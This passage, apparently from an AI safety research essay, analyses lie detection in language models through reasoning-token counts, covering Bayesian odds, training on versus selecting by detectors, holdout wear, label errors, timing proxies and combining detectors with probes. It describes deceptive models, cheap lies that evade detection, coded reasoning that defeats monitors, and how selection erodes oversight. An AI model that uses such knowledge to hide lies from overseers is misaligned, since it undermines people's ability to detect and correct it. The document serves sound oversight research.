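Redwood Research, in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, lists further uses for detection, short of persuading people to take drastic action. Detection might win a little more support for dealing with misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend). It might also let researchers test ways of removing the misalignment, and anyone convinced by the evidence could change their own plans.

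### High and low readings

Cheap lies do much more damage to the evidence from a low reading than to the evidence from a high one. Write c for the share of lies that are cheap, and assume that these cost the same as truthful answers. The other lies have a gap of d′. Take an answer whose cost is x standard deviations above the average for truthful answers. That cost is more common among lies than among truthful answers by a factor of

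L(x) = c + (1 − c)·exp(d′x − d′²/2).

Multiplying the original odds of a lie by L(x) gives the new odds. The table uses a d′ of 2 and a 1% starting chance of a lie.

| Cost of the answer, compared with the truthful average | Chance of a lie if no lies are cheap | Chance of a lie if half are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Equal | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 above | 1% | 1% |
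| 2 above | 7% | 4% |
| 3 above | 36% | 22% |

If every lie tends to raise the reading, a low reading is strong evidence of honesty. If half of lies don't (c = 0.5), even the lowest reading cannot push the chance of a lie below about half its starting value, because L(x) never falls below c. An overseer who does not know c therefore has no basis for trusting an answer with a low reading. If the model has stored its lies, a low reading may even be suspicious. With c at 0.5, a very high reading still raises the chance of a lie from 1% to 22%, which easily justifies a closer look.

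### Training on the signal, selecting by it or holding it out

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that discarding models that fail a test is much safer than training models to pass it. In its example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, 90% of aligned models pass the test and 90% of misaligned ones fail. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a developer who keeps trying methods until a model passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to its weights to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%.

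The same reasoning applies to a cost signal, except that models that lie with little extra effort always pass. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models are honest, 80 lie with much extra effort and 10 lie with little.

| How the developer uses the signal | Honest | Costly liars | Cheap liars | Chance that a remaining model is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds it out | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10% |
| Discards models with a cost gap | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
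| Trains on it, and all the costly liars learn cheap lies | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% |
| Trains on it, and half of them become honest | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |

Discarding the models that the detector flags improves the odds of deploying an honest one, but the only liars left are those the detector misses, so it can't expose them later. If the developer holds the signal out instead, the model doesn't improve, but the detector still has a chance of exposing any of the 80 costly liars that gets deployed.

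A reply to the post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the claim that training on a test is always worse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model which passes is aligned are

(chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes) × original odds.

Training on the test usually lowers the ratio in brackets, but it can raise the original odds by a larger factor. In the table, discarding models that fail turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, because honest models are nine times as likely to pass. If training makes half of the costly liars honest, the odds are even even when the test can no longer separate honest models from liars. If it makes more than half honest, training does better than discarding. Cundy and Gleave's experiments produced both honesty and evasion, so neither outcome is safe to assume.

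Discarding models is also expensive. In the table one candidate in five passes, so a developer would have to train five on average to get one that passes, and in the reply's example each run costs $10 billion. The reply's calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is very unrealistic according to a note beneath it. Because people with similar ideas design all the methods, each failure is evidence that the remaining ones are worse than the developer thought. According to the original post, the approach achieves little when good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, the chance that a model that passes is aligned is about 2%.

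### How held-out status wears away

A detector is no longer fully held out once its results influence which model a developer keeps. Choosing one of N models by their cost signal applies at most log₂ N bits of selection, where one bit is the information in the answer to one yes/no question. That is up to 4 bits for 16 models and up to 10 bits for 1,024.

Choosing among N candidates can make any kind of model at most N times as likely. If one candidate in 1,000 lies so easily that it always has the lowest reading, a developer who picks the model with the lowest reading out of 16 has about a 1.6% chance of getting such a model. Training on the signal has no comparable limit, because the algorithm adjusts the weights after every batch of scored answers.

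The actual amount of selection is usually smaller. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied the choice of the highest-scoring of n answers from one model, and the mathematics is the same for models that come from one training process. They proved that the KL divergence between selected and unselected answers is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

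a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For 16 candidates, this comes to 2.6 bits. The true figure can be far lower. If only two outcomes are possible and they are equally likely, the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however many candidates there are.

Selection adds up over repeated choices. Ten rounds of picking the best of four candidates apply up to 20 bits of selection, as much as picking the best of about a million candidates once.

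Selection weakens a detector in two ways. It favours models whose cost gaps were underestimated by chance, and it favours models whose cost gaps really are smaller. Only the first effect is easy to correct. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) showed that if m measurements each have random error of size σ, the one that looks best will look better than it is by at most σ√(2 ln m) on average. Suppose testers measure each model's cost gap to within about 10 tokens and pick the smallest gap among 16 models that are really identical. The chosen model's gap will look about 18 tokens smaller than it is, which is within Russo and Zou's limit of 24. Measuring it again with new questions removes this error, but doesn't undo a real shift towards models with smaller gaps.

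In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) suggest slowing the wear by revealing as little as possible about each result. They studied test data that analysts reuse. If all that the analysts have learned from the data fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ things they could have learned, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on fresh data. If the chance on fresh data is one in a million, ten pass-or-fail verdicts raise the limit to about one in a thousand. After 20 verdicts, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

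If failures are rare, the record of verdicts takes far fewer bits than one per verdict. For example, 100 tests with at most two failures have only 5,051 possible records, so each record holds about 12 bits of information. Dwork and colleagues base one of their methods on this. For a lie detector, this suggests that a separate team should run the tests, tell the developers only whether a model passed, and count how many decisions have depended on the answer.

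Even a careful team would find it hard to hold out a token count, because developers have their own reasons to lower it.

Overseers can also mislead themselves by reporting only their most striking results. Someone who tries 1,000 questions on an honest model and reports only the one with the largest cost gap will find a gap more than three standard errors above zero by chance alone. Redwood Research similarly warns that with enough optimization pressure, it may be possible to make any model look misaligned.

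### Testing a detector without reliable labels

To measure d′, researchers need answers that they can confidently label as lies or truths. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples do not yet exist for strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A false answer may instead be a reflex, role-play or a sincere statement of a belief that the prompt has changed.

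They found signs of the last two in Google's Gemini models. When a prompt from the MASK benchmark gave Gemini a character to play, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini. When a prompt instead told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Gemini may have believed the prompt, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

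These mistakes would distort a cost signal in different directions. If researchers label reflexes and changed beliefs as lies, lying will seem to take less work than it does, because neither requires the model to hold back a truth. Labeling role-play as lying may make lying seem to take more work, because the model has to work out its part.

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around the problem. Researchers could settle for detecting statements that a model represents as false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They could also rely on the model's written reasoning, train models to hold known beliefs, study deception that arises in realistic tasks, or hope that detectors built on simple cases will work on complex ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that each approach helps but none is enough, because most still require someone to establish what the model believes or intends.

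Relying on a model's written reasoning to identify its lies is particularly risky when testing a detector that counts tokens. The reasoning reveals only the lies that the model reasons about in writing, which are the most likely to take extra tokens. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals 60 of them in its reasoning, and a detector flags 64% of those 60 but only 5% of the other 40. Researchers who tested the detector only on the revealed lies would report that it catches 64% of lies, when it catches about 40%.

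Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* how much labels and lie types matter. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In most settings, they identified lies much as the MASK benchmark does, by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information about each case, and about 25% of them changed.

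Errors on that scale can make a good detector look poor. If a quarter of the labels in each class are wrong, even a perfect detector will have a measured AUROC of only 0.75. The reviewed labels are better but still uncertain. A human annotator checked about ten examples of most types, and GPT-5 agreed with her on all the cases of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but on only 70% of the cases in which a model gave a false account of its reasoning.

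Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma-3 models to read a conversation and answer whether they had lied in it. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but on other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Adding more types of lie to the training data did not help. Detectors tended to transfer between types of lie that were similar on the surface. Those trained on models that falsely denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, but those trained on factual lies did not work on role-played ones.

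A detector based on token count has less opportunity to learn surface features, because only its cut-off is fitted. But a cut-off chosen on one kind of question can fail just as badly on another, since some subjects need longer reasoning whether or not the model lies. Morales and colleagues recommend that a detector take the type of question into account. Researchers could test how well cut-offs transfer by choosing them on half of Hopkins and colleagues' settings and trying them on the rest, with GPT-OSS or another reasoning model.

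Smith and colleagues think that overseers will need evidence that a detector works before they take costly steps such as pausing deployment, or even investigating in depth. Using a detector to choose which answers to check first requires less evidence, because a useless one does no worse than picking at random.

### When an overseer can see the count

Outside auditors may be able to count reasoning tokens even when a company such as OpenAI keeps the reasoning secret. Counting would also remain possible if models learned to write their reasoning in code, one of the developments that Smith and colleagues expect could defeat monitors.

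If the company also withholds the token count, response time can replace it, though how well it does so varies. Morales and colleagues found correlations between time and token count of 0.97 and above for the models they ran on their own machines, but 0.78 for GPT-OSS, which ran on another company's servers. An earlier study they cite found a correlation of only 0.37 for GPT-4o. If the delays are random, d′ shrinks roughly in proportion to the correlation, so a d′ of 1 based on token count would fall to about 0.8 for GPT-OSS and 0.4 for GPT-4o when based on time.

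Limits on reasoning can remove the signal even when the token count is public. Suppose that truthful answers average 400 tokens and lies 500, with a standard deviation of 100, and that the company stops all reasoning at 450. About 31% of truthful answers and 69% of lies will reach the limit, and the overseer cannot use the count to tell them apart. The overseer can then no longer choose a false-alarm rate of 5%. The strictest remaining rule is to flag every answer that reaches the limit. In the example of 10,000 answers, that rule would produce more than 3,100 flags, of which 2% would be lies. The overseer would have nothing to compare if a fixed budget made every answer equally long, or if the model did all its reasoning without writing it down.

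### Adding a token count to probes and questions

Overseers who can read a model's activations or question it usually have a better signal than a token count. In tests by Hopkins and colleagues, Qwen3-235B identified lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked, while smaller models did little better than chance. Models of every size did better when asked whether "the assistant" in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" A model playing a part may stay in character when questioned, and it may be unable to report why it gave an answer. Some models in these experiments picked an answer because it had a star beside it, then explained the choice without mentioning the star.

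A weaker detector can still improve on a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. When their errors are independent, the best combination has

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

A probe with a d′ of 2 catches 64% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Adding an independent token count with a d′ of 1 raises that to 72%, and a count with a d′ of 0.5 raises it to 66%. But if the stronger count's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the probe's, the count adds nothing.

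A flag is also more convincing when independent detectors agree. Suppose two detectors each have a d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 answers with 100 lies, both would flag about 7 lies and 25 truthful answers. About one in five of the answers flagged by both would therefore be a lie, compared with one in 20 for a single detector, but about 93 lies would not be flagged by both. A footnote to *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* suggests that a few decent detectors could be as good as one very good one, provided they are independent.

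Nobody appears to have measured whether token counts and probes err independently, and there are reasons to expect either answer. A lie that takes no extra written work may still leave a trace in the activations, and coded reasoning that confuses a monitor still adds to the token count. But if training makes a lie automatic, the model may neither work out the truth nor represent it while answering, and both detectors would fail. Cooney and colleagues found that a probe on the answer did little better than guessing on lies they had trained into models. A second signal would be most valuable for such lies, but they are also the ones most likely to take little extra work.

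Token counts and direct questioning might work better in sequence. An overseer could use the counts to choose which answers to ask about, then count tokens again as the model replies. A false denial is another lie, and a question not covered by a prepared story may require new reasoning even if the original answer did not.

Researchers could measure how far the errors overlap by running a probe, a questioner and a token count on the same labelled answers and comparing which lies each one misses. They could then train a model against one of these detectors and see how much worse the other two get at catching the lies it still tells.
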